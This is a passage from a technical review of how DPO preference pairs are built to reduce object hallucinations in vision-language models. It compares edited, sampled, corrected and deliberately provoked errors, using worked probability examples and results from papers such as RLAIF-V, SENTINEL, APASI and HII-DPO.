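The main objection to injected errors is that the model may never make them. Suppose the VLM's real mistake about the broccoli photograph is to report a fork instead of a spoon. Both responses in the tomato pair contain "with a spoon beside it". Training makes those words more likely after "broccoli and carrots" and less likely after "broccoli and tomatoes", and the two effects largely cancel. The model becomes less likely to mention tomatoes, which it was not going to mention anyway, and its preference for a fork over a spoon stays about as strong as before. Because the tomato sentence was already improbable, the squeezing effect could even make the fork more likely.

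Some evidence supports the objection. POVID improved when Zhou and colleagues added the model's own errors, and *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) reports better results with a model's own hallucinations than with ones GPT-4o wrote.

An editor could write "fork". The rejected response would then be the same string that the VLM produces, and DPO would treat it the same way. HALVA tries to aim edits at likely mistakes by using a list of objects that often appear together, but this did not clearly help. Pairs built from that list gave a response-level CHAIR score of 45.0, worse than the 39.6 from pairs with replacements from a language model, though the latter set had somewhat more examples. General statistics about which objects appear together may be a poor guide to what a particular VLM gets wrong.

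Defenders of editing can reply that sampling tends to miss rare mistakes. A mistake that the model makes once in a thousand answers has less than a 2 percent chance of appearing in sixteen samples, but an editor can write it as often as the trainer likes. VaPR uses this freedom to spread its errors over colours, sizes, numbers and positions, which is useful because most of the corrections that Yu, Yao and colleagues collected did not concern objects.

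Covering rare errors helps only if what the model learns from them carries over to new images, and VaPR's results on this are mixed. On CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgement, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved at counting from 54.3 to 57.2 percent but fell from 71.2 to 70.8 on spatial relations and from 56.3 to 54.3 on judging distances. The 13B model barely changed at counting but gained 1.7 points on spatial relations and 3.9 on judging distances. Rare errors also contribute little to a hallucination rate, so someone training a model only to lower that rate has less reason to include them.

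However, pairs can be as precise as edited ones without any editing. *HII-DPO* (2026) searches the VLM's own answers for two that begin identically and diverge at one sentence, which is accurate in one answer and contains a hallucinated object in the other.

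## The case for rejecting the model's own mistakes

Suppose the VLM is describing the broccoli photograph and has written "A plate of broccoli and carrots, with a". For simplicity, assume only three words can come next. The model gives "fork", its habitual mistake, a probability of 0.6. The right word, "spoon", has 0.3, and "knife", which is also wrong, has 0.1. A trainer can pair "spoon" with either wrong word. The DPO loss treats the two pairs alike, but they have different effects on the probability of "fork".

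Call the hallucinated word $h$, the correct word $c$ and the other wrong word $z$. The model computes a raw score, or logit, $s_k$ for each word, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. Raising the log probability of one word moves all the logits:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial s_k}=\mathbb{1}[k=c]-p_k$$

When both halves of a pair share the preceding text, DPO subtracts the same expression for the rejected word, and $p_k$ cancels:

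$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_k}\big(\log p_c-\log p_z\big)=\mathbb{1}[k=c]-\mathbb{1}[k=z]$$

Preferring "spoon" to "knife" therefore raises the spoon's logit, lowers the knife's and leaves the fork's where it was. The fork loses probability only because the spoon has gained some. If each trained logit moves by 1, the probabilities become:

| Update | Fork | Spoon | Knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
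| Prefer spoon to knife | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Prefer spoon to fork | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Both updates increase the log ratio between the two trained words by 2, which gives a margin of 0.2 at $\beta=0.1$. The loss therefore falls by the same amount, but a model that samples its words still writes "fork" 41 percent of the time after the first update and 19 percent after the second. The knife pair also requires twice the step (0.69 instead of 0.35) to make "spoon" the most likely word.

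In a real VLM the logits depend on shared parameters, so an update changes the logits of other words too. The better update depends only on rejecting "fork", regardless of who wrote the rejected response. The argument for using the model's own responses is that they show which word to reject.

Yu, Xu and colleagues make a related argument about imitating external text. Suppose $z$ is now a correct but unusual word from an external writer, and training simply raises its probability. They argue that the hallucinated word then stays more probable than any other correct word, which is true for small steps. They also state that the gap between the two cannot shrink, but the last line of their proof has a sign error. With the probabilities above and an imitation step of 1, the hallucinated word falls to 0.41 and the other correct word to 0.28, so the gap narrows from 0.30 to 0.13. Their proof also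 leaves out the effect of a rejected response. The calculation for DPO pairs better supports their conclusion that training should suppress the model's dominant error directly.

### Sampling answers and ranking them

One way to find the model's mistakes is to let it answer the same question several times and have a judge pick the worse one of two answers. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image, the question and the sampling settings fixed and changes only the random seed, so both answers in each pair come from the same distribution and have much the same style.

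Yu, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to split each response into single factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turn each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open VLM answers, and the claim counts as wrong if "no" is more probable than "yes". The response with fewer wrong claims becomes the preferred one. They keep at most two pairs per prompt to reduce training compute. They also drop pairs with a very short preferred response, so that the average difference in length is less than one word.

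With the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5 to 10.5 percent. On 146 questions and descriptions that people checked, the rate fell from 67.1 to 44.5 percent. Reported Object HalBench rates for the trained model vary, but all are far below the starting rate. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 7.8 percent, and Yu, Xu and colleagues list 14.7 percent.

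The judge does not have to be stronger than the model it judges. When OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter VLM, checked its own responses, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4 to 4.5 percent. Checking one claim at a time is easier than writing a description, so a model can catch its own errors.

How the judge works matters a great deal, though. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared several judges and had people check the order of the resulting pairs:

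| Judging method | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5 |
| Whole responses at once | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| Claim by claim, OmniLMM | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| Claim by claim, standard judge | 96.7 | 20.6 |

An existing set of pairs that GPT-4V had ranked agreed with people in 92.3 percent of cases and brought the rate to 37.9 percent.

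Sampling from one model also helped on its own. The rate was 25.7 percent with pairs that lacked this control over style and 10.1 percent with pairs that had it.

Zhou and colleagues' objection to ranking still applies to RLAIF-V. A response with two wrong claims ranks above one with four, so it becomes the preferred response despite its errors.

### Requiring a clean answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues deal with the objection by classifying each whole response as either hallucinated or clean. They draw five responses per prompt and keep the prompt only if it yields at least one of each. They then use the response with the lowest estimated probability of hallucination as the preferred response and the one with the highest as the rejected response.

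The judge is a classifier built by adding an output layer to Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM. Its inputs are the image, the question, a reference answer and the response. To train it, Yu, Xu and colleagues took questions and reference answers from POVID and had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer the questions. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, then rated each response from 0 to 6 using the reference answer and a list of the objects labelled in the image in COCO. Responses rated 0 to 2 counted as hallucinated and the rest as clean, which gave 8,400 labelled responses.

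The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 in 90 percent of held-out cases. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the cases without seeing the pictures, so the classifier's accuracy as judged by humans could be higher or lower. The method also needs a reference answer for every prompt, whereas RLAIF-V does not.

Discarding prompts with only clean or only hallucinated samples made a clear difference, even though it removed nearly half the training data:

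| Training data | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered prompts | 13.67 | 34 |
| All prompts | 19.00 | 65 |

Without the filter, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's 61 percent. The filter removes pairs whose preferred response contains a hallucination and pairs whose rejected response is fine. The experiment does not show which kind did more harm.

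The full method, which includes the filter and reweights the pairs, cut the Object HalBench rate from 55.00 percent for the original model to 12.33 percent. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell from 34.7 to 13.6 percent, while coverage fell from 51.6 to 48.6 percent. The model still mentions most of the objects it mentioned before, so the improvement cannot come entirely from mentioning fewer objects.

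The filter has a cost that these scores do not show. If the model hallucinates on a prompt with probability $q$, and the five samples are independent, the chance that the prompt survives is

$$1-q^5-(1-q)^5$$

If the model answers a prompt wrongly with probability $q$, the chance that five samples include both a right and a wrong answer is 94 percent at $q=0.5$, but only 23 percent at $q=0.95$ and 5 percent at $q=0.99$. A filter that requires both therefore keeps the prompts on which the model is inconsistent and discards most of those on which it is consistently wrong. Rare mistakes are also missed, because they seldom appear in the samples.

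### Counting objects with a detector

For object hallucinations alone, the judge can be much simpler. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, use the CHAIR measure to build training pairs. They sample two responses per prompt and run an object detector, DETR, on the image. The detector's list of objects replaces the human annotations that CHAIR normally uses. They prefer the response with the smaller share of unlisted objects.

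Dropping tied pairs removed nearly 90 percent of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This had a smaller effect than Yu, Xu and colleagues' filter. At $\beta=0.2$, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 11.3 percent with the ties in random order and 8.6 percent without them. So many random labels may have done so little damage because they push the model in both directions and partly cancel out.

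Changing $\beta$ shows the price of a lower hallucination rate. On AMBER, both the hallucinations and the coverage of LLaVA-1.5-7B went down with it:

| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| $\beta=0.3$ | 16.2 | 47.4 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 14.7 | 46.6 |

In one example, the original model described a woman painting a wall and added two other people and a chair that were not there. After training, it left these out and mentioned the woman's glasses, which it had missed. It also left out a couch that Compagnoni and colleagues had not marked as an error.

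The scoring rule encourages this sort of caution because the short reply "A plate of broccoli" never scores worse than a fuller description. If the detector misses the spoon, the correct sentence about broccoli, carrots and a spoon scores one third, which is worse than the short reply's score, so training would push the model away from a true statement.

The evaluation also favours the method, since CHAIR and Object HalBench count errors in the same COCO categories that the training signal uses. The improvement is also large on AMBER, which is more independent because it has its own annotations. Results on general benchmarks were mixed. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained slightly on ScienceQA and lost 1.7 points on AI2D, a test of reading diagrams. The newer LLaVA-MORE-8B lost between 2 and 3 points on both.

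### Correcting the answer and rejecting the original

Trainers can correct the model's answers even when it makes the same mistake every time, because they do not need it to produce a correct answer itself. If the model writes "with a fork beside it" and someone changes "fork" to "spoon", the original sentence becomes the rejected response and the corrected sentence becomes the preferred one.

Three early methods worked this way. In RLHF-V, people corrected the model's responses. In HA-DPO, GPT-4 corrected them and then rewrote both responses in each pair in its own style, so the rejected response kept the model's mistake but not its wording. HSA-DPO trained a model on GPT-4V's annotations to detect hallucinations and passed what it found to a rewriting step, which produced about 6,000 pairs. OPA-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, also starts from corrected responses.

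Human corrections reduced hallucination with relatively little data. Peng and colleagues list a response-level hallucination rate of 12.2 percent on Object HalBench for RLHF-V after training on 1,400 examples. The rate for their own method, which needs no annotators, was 39.0 percent after 2,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the corrections, because the RLHF-V model has 13 billion parameters and theirs has 7 billion. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V's pairs, its rate was 28.5 percent.

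The results reported for HA-DPO are less consistent. Peng and colleagues report a rate of 37.0 percent; Yu, Zhang and colleagues report 39.9 percent; and Yu, Xu and colleagues report 53.3 percent. The last figure would mean almost no improvement.

In Peng and colleagues' comparison, HSA-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucination rate from 46.0 to 5.3 percent. The method gives more weight to severe hallucinations. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 6.7 percent, so most of the gain came from the pairs rather than the weighting. The model's score on MM-Vet, a set of open questions that GPT-4 grades, fell from 36.0 to 33.7.

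More recent work by Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, makes smaller corrections, editing only the clinically wrong words. In medicine, a single word, such as "left" instead of "right", can make an answer wrong. For questions about medical images, GPT-4o mini finds the phrase in the VLM's response that gives the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. If the phrase is wrong, it is replaced with the correct one to create the preferred response, and the original becomes the rejected response. For radiology reports, Gemini 3 Flash may change at most two or three words per sentence.

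When the VLM's answer is already right, it becomes the preferred response, and the editor writes a plausible but wrong version as the rejected one. The data set therefore contains both the model's own mistakes and errors that the editor added to the model's sentences.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by training HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical VLM, on three versions of the pairs. The scores are accuracies on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images:

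| Preferred and rejected responses | SLAKE (%) | VQA-RAD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer and the model's own response | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Both in the short style of the reference | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| Both in the model's style, with only the wrong phrase changed | 63.6 | 58.1 |

The pairs in the first row did worst, even though their rejected responses come straight from the model, because the two responses in each pair differ in style as well as content. In a related test, the model learned to copy the length of the reference answers without becoming more accurate. Once the styles match, the benefit of using the model's own phrasing is less clear, since it helped on SLAKE and hurt on VQA-RAD.

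The loss matters as well. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues apply the preference only to the words that differ between the two responses, much as HALVA does, and add KL penalties in both directions to keep the rest of the model stable. In a separate comparison on SLAKE, a model trained on pairs in its own style scored 64.3 with ordinary DPO and 68.1 with the full loss, which also uses altered images. When they removed the penalties, the score for radiology reports dropped from 80.7 to 58.4. Applying the preference to only a few words evidently requires something else to keep the other words stable, as HALVA's results had already suggested.

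### Intervening at the first wrong sentence

Long descriptions pose a further problem because one mistake can lead to others. For example, a model that mentions a fork that isn't there may go on to describe a knife beside it. In descriptions of 300 COCO images, Peng and colleagues found that hallucinated objects became more common as the text went on, until the vague summary at the end. When they removed the hallucinated objects from the second sentence, the later sentences contained fewer hallucinations.

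Peng and colleagues' method, SENTINEL, therefore builds pairs from single sentences. The VLM writes several candidates for the next sentence. A parser extracts the objects from each candidate, and two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, look for them in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it mentions an object that neither detector finds, and as clean if both detectors find every object. SENTINEL ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.

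Each pair consists of a clean sentence and a hallucinated one. The clean sentence then becomes part of the description, the VLM proposes the next sentence, and the process repeats. Both responses in a pair therefore follow the same error-free text, which makes the setting similar to the fork example. The loss is ordinary DPO with that text added to the prompt. For the preferred response, Peng and colleagues choose clean sentences that mention something already in the description. These worked slightly better than sentences about unrelated objects and needed fewer pairs.

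Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with SENTINEL on 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 images cut its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7 to 4.3 percent, and its hallucination rate on AMBER from 35.5 to 14.6 percent. RLAIF-V had a similar rate on AMBER, 15.7 percent, but its accuracy on HallusionBench was only 35.4 percent, compared with 46.9 for the original model and 47.6 for SENTINEL. Peng and colleagues do not report AMBER's coverage score. They had GPT-4o mini rate the level of detail, which rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10, but the rater saw only the text, so it could not tell whether the descriptions left out real objects.

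Several variations help to explain the result:

| Training pairs | Object HalBench, response level (%) |
|---|---|
| SENTINEL | 4.3 |
| Both sentences reworded by GPT-4 | 4.8 |
| Preceding text written by the model in the ordinary way | 8.6 |
| Whole descriptions instead of sentences | 10.1 |
| Preceding text containing hallucinations | 14.3 |

Pairs of whole descriptions worked less well than pairs of sentences, even though there were as many of them and each matched a description containing as few hallucinations as possible with one containing as many as possible. This supports building pairs from single sentences. It also helped to keep the preceding text free of hallucinations, probably because this trains the model at the point where a mistake would first appear.

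The rewording test is the most direct evidence on whether to use the model's own mistakes as rejected responses. GPT-4 changed the style of the chosen and rejected responses but kept their content, so the rejected response still contained the model's error, now in GPT-4's words. The hallucination rate rose by only half a percentage point, or one or two descriptions in 300. The MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3, so the unfamiliar style did some harm. For reducing hallucinations, though, using the model's own errors seems to matter more than using its own wording.

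In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) retrained the same models on SENTINEL's published pairs. The rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 5.9 percent, about five more descriptions in 300 than in the original paper. The method also reduced the rate for Qwen2-VL-2B, a newer model, from only 16.1 percent to 2.5 percent, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can still make enough of them to learn from.

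When Ko and colleagues trained on the sentences without the preceding text, LLaVA's hallucination rate was 27.4 percent, and Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 35.5 to 39.9 percent. Without the text before it, a sentence from the middle of a description is an odd answer to the original question, and the training no longer matches the situation in which the model made the mistake.

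They also measured how much the preceding text affects what the model has learned, by subtracting the margin without the text from the margin with it. After ordinary DPO, the difference was close to zero for most pairs. The model had learned to prefer the clean sentence, but its preference was nearly as strong when the preceding text was missing. Across several models, a larger difference correlated with fewer hallucinations, though this does not show that one causes the other.

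Ko and colleagues then trained directly for a larger difference by adding two terms to the loss. The first rewards a larger difference, and the second keeps the margin positive when the text is missing. Without the second term, the model could widen the difference by getting worse when the text is missing. Together, the terms lowered LLaVA's rate from 5.9 to 4.8 percent, but neither helped alone. The reduction amounts to three or four descriptions, so it is only modest evidence that SENTINEL's pairs contain information that DPO fails to use.

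### Shared hallucinations and mistaken judges

Two samples are most likely to share the model's most likely mistake. If the model produces "fork" with probability 0.6, two independent samples both contain it 36 percent of the time, and at 0.95 this rises to 90 percent. When both contain it, the training pushes on "fork" largely cancel, as they did for the spoon in the tomato pair.

When both responses in a pair make the same large error, RLAIF-V can still use the pair if they differ in some other claim, so training may correct small errors and leave the large one. Yu, Xu and colleagues discard the prompt if all five samples are wrong, which prevents harm but means the model learns nothing from it. SENTINEL reduces the problem by sampling one sentence at a time, because the model is more likely to produce a sentence without errors than a whole description without errors. Only correcting the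 response removes the problem entirely, but the correct word may be one that the model would hardly ever write.

Mistaken labels can do more damage than shared errors. If the judge mistakenly prefers "fork" to "spoon" in the three-word example, the same update raises the probability of "fork" from 0.60 to 0.89. When a judge is right with probability $a$ and its errors are random, correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, so the average update at the start of training is proportional to $2a-1$. The average update is 93 percent as large as with a perfect judge if the judge is right 96.7 percent of the time, and a third as large if it is right 66.7 percent of the time.

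RLAIF-V's results fell faster than that. The judge with 66.7 percent agreement lowered the hallucination rate by 1.4 points, while the one with 96.7 percent lowered it by 33.9. One possible reason is that a judge's errors are systematic. If it regularly favours confident or detailed answers, for example, the model can learn that preference from thousands of consistent labels. The figures do not prove that this happened, because the relation between the push and the final hallucination rate may not be linear.

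Detectors make consistent errors of their own, and Peng and colleagues tested the effect of using a second detector to check the first. The trained model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 14.3 percent with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3 percent with YOLO World alone, and 6.6 percent with both. In the full method, ignoring objects the detectors disagreed on gave a rate of 4.3 percent, compared with 10.3 percent when they were treated as real and 8.3 percent when they were treated as hallucinated.

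Two detectors can still miss the same small or half-hidden object, and the model then learns not to mention it. The detectors check only whether objects exist, but SENTINEL's training also reduced some other kinds of error. On AMBER's yes/no questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 rose from 82.4 to 88.7 for the existence of objects, from 69.9 to 74.8 for their number and from 64.0 to 67.6 for attributes such as colour.

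## The case for provoking the model into errors

A trainer who samples a VLM's ordinary answers has to wait for a mistake and then needs a judge to recognise it. Mistakes become more frequent and easier to recognise if the trainer makes the task harder by blurring the photograph, hiding an object, asking a misleading question or switching off part of the model's attention. Whatever the model then writes becomes the rejected response. The wording is still the model's own, and the trainer knows what caused the error.

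Suppose a knife appears in 2 percent of a VLM's answers about the broccoli photograph, but in 30 percent when the photograph is blurred. The chance that at least one of five sampled answers includes the knife is then about 10 percent for the clear photograph and 83 percent for the blurred one.

The trainer may not need a judge either. Let $a$ be the probability that the model gets a detail wrong with the clear photograph, which supplies the preferred response, and $b$ the probability with the spoiled one, which supplies the rejected response. If the two are independent, the pair has the right order with probability $(1-a)b$ and the reverse order with probability $a(1-b)$. Otherwise both responses are right or both are wrong. Reversed pairs cancel correct ones, so the average push at the start of training is proportional to

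$$(1-a)b-a(1-b)=b-a$$

Suppose a model errs on 30 percent of clear photographs and 80 percent of degraded ones. Using its answers to the clear photographs as chosen responses and its answers to the degraded ones as rejected responses gives, on average, half the training signal of perfectly ordered pairs, because the error rates differ by 50 percentage points. Nobody has to check the labels.

This calculation accounts for how many errors the model makes, but not which ones. If blurring makes the VLM write "knife" instead of its usual error, "fork", training does little to correct "fork", as in the three-word example. The trainer has to degrade the input enough for the model to err, but not so much that it makes errors it wouldn't usually make, as happened when POVID's noise made "pixel" the most probable word.

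### Writing about an object without seeing the image

POVID was one of several early attempts in 2024 to provoke the model into errors. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* proposed bias-driven hallucination sampling, which hides part of the image from the model's attention while it writes the rejected response. STIC used corrupted images and misleading questions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, argue that bad prompts and corrupted images do not reproduce the patterns of real hallucinations. Their method, APASI, removes the image completely but controls what the model writes about.

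The VLM first describes every training image, and these descriptions become the preferred responses. A program lists the objects in each description and counts how often each pair appears together across all the descriptions. It then picks a sentence to replace, favouring later ones, and looks for an object that is missing from the description but often appears with the objects in it. The VLM receives the question, the preceding text and an opening such as "There is a table", and completes the sentence without the image. In a description of a man with a kite, the VLM added that the table was "possibly for holding the kite or other items". The new sentence replaces the old one, and the rest of the description is unchanged.

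The descriptions average 5.5 sentences, and APASI normally replaces 20 percent of the sentences, so a typical rejected response contains one invented sentence. The preferred response may also contain hallucinations, as long as it has fewer than the rejected one.

With about 23,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level CHAIR score fell from 51.0 to 38.1. The amount of data mattered a great deal: 6,000 pairs brought the score to only 46.0, while 130,000 brought it to 23.2. Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on pairs made from its own descriptions, went from 44.4 to 23.8. Lu and colleagues also varied how they made the errors:

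| Rejected response for LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR, response level |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0 |
| Sentence about a likely object (APASI) | 38.1 |
| Sentence about a random object | 44.4 |
| Likely object swapped in as a single word | 49.6 |
| Sentence written without a named object | 66.7 |

Likely objects worked better than random ones, which supports targeting the model's habits. The single-word swaps were crude, and one described a man holding a car with long streamers, so their poor result is weak evidence about careful edits like those in VaPR.

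The last row is the most surprising because training made the model worse. Lu and colleagues explain that a model without an image or a named object does not reliably hallucinate. In the kite example, it wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky, which they judged to be correct. Invalid pairs alone would weaken the training but need not reverse its effect. The effect may have reversed because $b-a$ was negative. The replaced sentences came mostly from late in the descriptions, where hallucinations are common, and vague sentences written without the image may have named fewer false objects than the originals.

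Even when APASI names an object, that object may be in the image, because APASI treats any object the description does not mention as absent, without checking the image. If the VLM described the broccoli and carrots but left out the spoon, APASI could add a sentence about a spoon and then train the model to avoid that sentence. Lu and colleagues report that the object-level CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 7.8 to 6.0, but they do not report coverage, so some of the improvement may come from the model mentioning fewer objects.

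APASI also trained a model for three rounds, using the latest version to rewrite the pairs each time. It replaced 60, then 40, then 20 percent of the sentences, to move from obvious differences to subtle ones. The final CHAIR score was 31.7, but this does not isolate the benefit of the schedule, since the model also received three rounds of training instead of one. In a comparison of schedules on MM-Vet, the score rose steadily with the decreasing rate and fluctuated when the rate was fixed or increasing.

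### Hiding the object the model expects

*HII-DPO* keeps the scene and hides one object. A detector finds COCO objects in a photograph, and a program masks one of them repeatedly until the detector no longer finds it. The VLM then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention the hidden object, the image goes into the training set. Typical cases are a bathroom without its sink and a railway without its train.

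The VLM then describes the selected images, and the detector sorts its sentences into pairs, as in SENTINEL. Both sentences in each pair are the VLM's own descriptions of the masked image, which is also the image used in training. The trainer therefore doesn't have to assume that an error made on one image would also occur on another, but does have to assume that a model that learns not to mention a hidden train will also make fewer errors on ordinary photographs.

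The training images came from a pool of 8,000 photographs in Visual Genome. Several controls help to separate the effect of masking from the rest of the procedure:

| Training pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| SENTINEL, unmasked images | 5.5 | 14.6 |
| Randomly chosen masked objects | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| Masked objects the model still mentions | 4.0 | 13.5 |
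| The same images, with whole responses as pairs | 12.5 | 16.9 |

SENTINEL did better than random masking, so hiding objects is not enough to improve on the model's ordinary mistakes. Selecting the images that still produced the hallucination improved on them by only four or five descriptions in 300 on Object HalBench. SENTINEL also used different photographs, so the comparison is less exact.

Even the gap between random and selected masking depends on details of the set-up, so it needs some caution. Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 increased the hallucination rate from 4.0 to 9.3 percent, as much as choosing the objects at random did. Masking only once instead of repeatedly gave 9.2 percent. These variants may have harmed training for the reasons the paper suggests, such as less varied data or partly visible objects.

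The method also worked on newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0 to 2.8 percent, although its MM-Vet score dropped from 72.0 to 69.8. LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 33.8.

Masked photographs are also unusual images. When a train-sized patch is masked in a photograph of a railway, it is not unreasonable to guess that it hides a train, even if the model should not report one. In one of the paper's examples, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated a bench and a person in a masked park scene. The trained model mentioned neither, but it described a tree trunk against a striking black background, apparently treating the mask as part of the photograph.

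### Erasing details and adding noise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, start from cases in which a VLM attends to the right part of an image and still answers wrongly. They create two pairs for each image and question:

| Pair | Source of the preferred response | Source of the rejected response | Image used in the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Original image plus a crop of the key region | Image with that region erased | Original |
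| Robustness | Original image, with contrastive decoding | Image with added noise | Noisy |

To find the key region, a program slides windows of several sizes over the model's attention map and chooses the one that stands out most from its surroundings. Contrastive decoding, used for the robustness pairs, compares the model's logits for the original and noisy images at each step:

$$s_k=(1+\lambda)\,s_k^{\text{original}}-\lambda\,s_k^{\text{noisy}}$$

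Setting $\lambda=0.1$ slightly shifts probability from words that are more likely with the noisy image to words that are more likely with the original. The model samples only from words that are already plausible given the original image.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for provoking errors. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters that mainly handle visual information. A pair changes them in proportion to

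$$\Delta=\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)-\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)$$

When an editor changes only a few words, the two gradients are similar and $\Delta$ is small. Responses based on a good and a bad view should depend on the image to different degrees, which would make $\Delta$ larger. This assumes that the size of the gradient is linked to dependence on the image. A large $\Delta$ is also not necessarily useful. The unrelated sentence about two men on a motorcycle would produce one too, without teaching the model much about forks and spoons.

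The experiments used images and questions from RLHF-V but not its human corrections. After filtering, 5,446 pairs remained. AMBER's hallucination rates before and after training were:

| Model | Original (%) | DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections (%) | P²-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

The result for LLaVA is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper's ablation study lists 29.3 percent for the same method. In that study, focus pairs alone gave 33.6 percent and robustness pairs alone gave 34.7 percent. Removing an extra loss term that compares the preferred response under the enhanced and erased views gave 33.1 percent. The components therefore work better together. However, no variant takes its rejected responses from the intact image, so it is hard to know whether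 erasing the key region produces better training data than ordinary sampling would.

The robustness pairs have a more direct use. When Zhang and colleagues added moderate noise to POPE's images, the trained model's F1 score was more than four points higher than the original LLaVA's. One would expect this improvement, since the model had trained on noisy images.

### Switching off attention heads

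The trainer can also interfere with the model instead of the image. A VLM's language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that bring in information from the relevant part of an image.

They asked VLMs to draw a box around an object described in words, such as a particular person in a group. Let $Q$ be the tokens of the model's output, $K$ the visual tokens inside the correct box, and $\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$ the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays from token $t$ to token $j$. The head's score for one example is

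$$\Theta_{l,h}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t\in Q}\sum_{j\in K}\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$$

The ranking of attention heads comes from averaging over 200 examples. Silencing the top 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 784 heads cut its accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard test of this task, from 86.2 to 7.5 percent, while silencing 20 random heads left it at 86.1 percent. With the top heads silenced, the model still wrote its boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place.

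Silencing some of a model's attention heads makes it easy to produce fluent wrong answers. Park and colleagues took preferred responses from the intact model and rejected responses from the same model with the top 20 heads silenced, then applied ordinary DPO to 6,000 such pairs. Average accuracy on RefCOCO and two related benchmarks rose by 0.78 percentage points. The improvement was smaller in a control that silenced 20 random heads for each example.

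The control confirms that the choice of heads matters, but it is a weak test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracies on RefCOCO give a $b-a$ of 0.787 for the retrieval heads and 0.001 for random heads. Silencing random heads hardly increases the model's mistakes, so there is almost no reason to prefer one response in a pair over the other. The experiment shows that rejected responses need to be worse than preferred ones. Testing whether these particular errors are useful would require comparing them with equally frequent errors from another source, such as the intact model's own misplaced boxes.

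The gain is small for such a large difference in accuracy. The intact model may seldom make the errors that training suppresses, though its high starting accuracy and the low learning rate could also explain the result. Park and colleagues measured how well the model locates objects, not how often it hallucinates, and improving each may require training on different errors. In their examples of ordinary questions, models with silenced heads wrongly answered that a bicycle and a purple jet were absent, which is the opposite of inventing a fork that isn't there.

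### Corrupting the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer, and a hallucination in the chain can carry over into the answer. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that after training with OPA-DPO, answers contained no hallucinated objects when the chain contained none. They also found that preference pairs that differed in both chain and answer reduced hallucinations about as much as pairs that differed only in the answer. They concluded that with ordinary DPO, the model learns mostly from the answer, and its chain is not trained enough.

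An earlier method, from February 2026, provokes errors in the chain by spoiling the model's inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, first have Qwen3-VL, a stronger VLM, correct the model's chain with the help of the image and a reference answer. The corrected chain is the preferred response. It has three rejected counterparts:

- the model's original chain;
- a chain written after random masks have covered 30 percent of the image;
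- a chain written under a prompt that tells the model to rely on what is usual in text and partly ignore the image.

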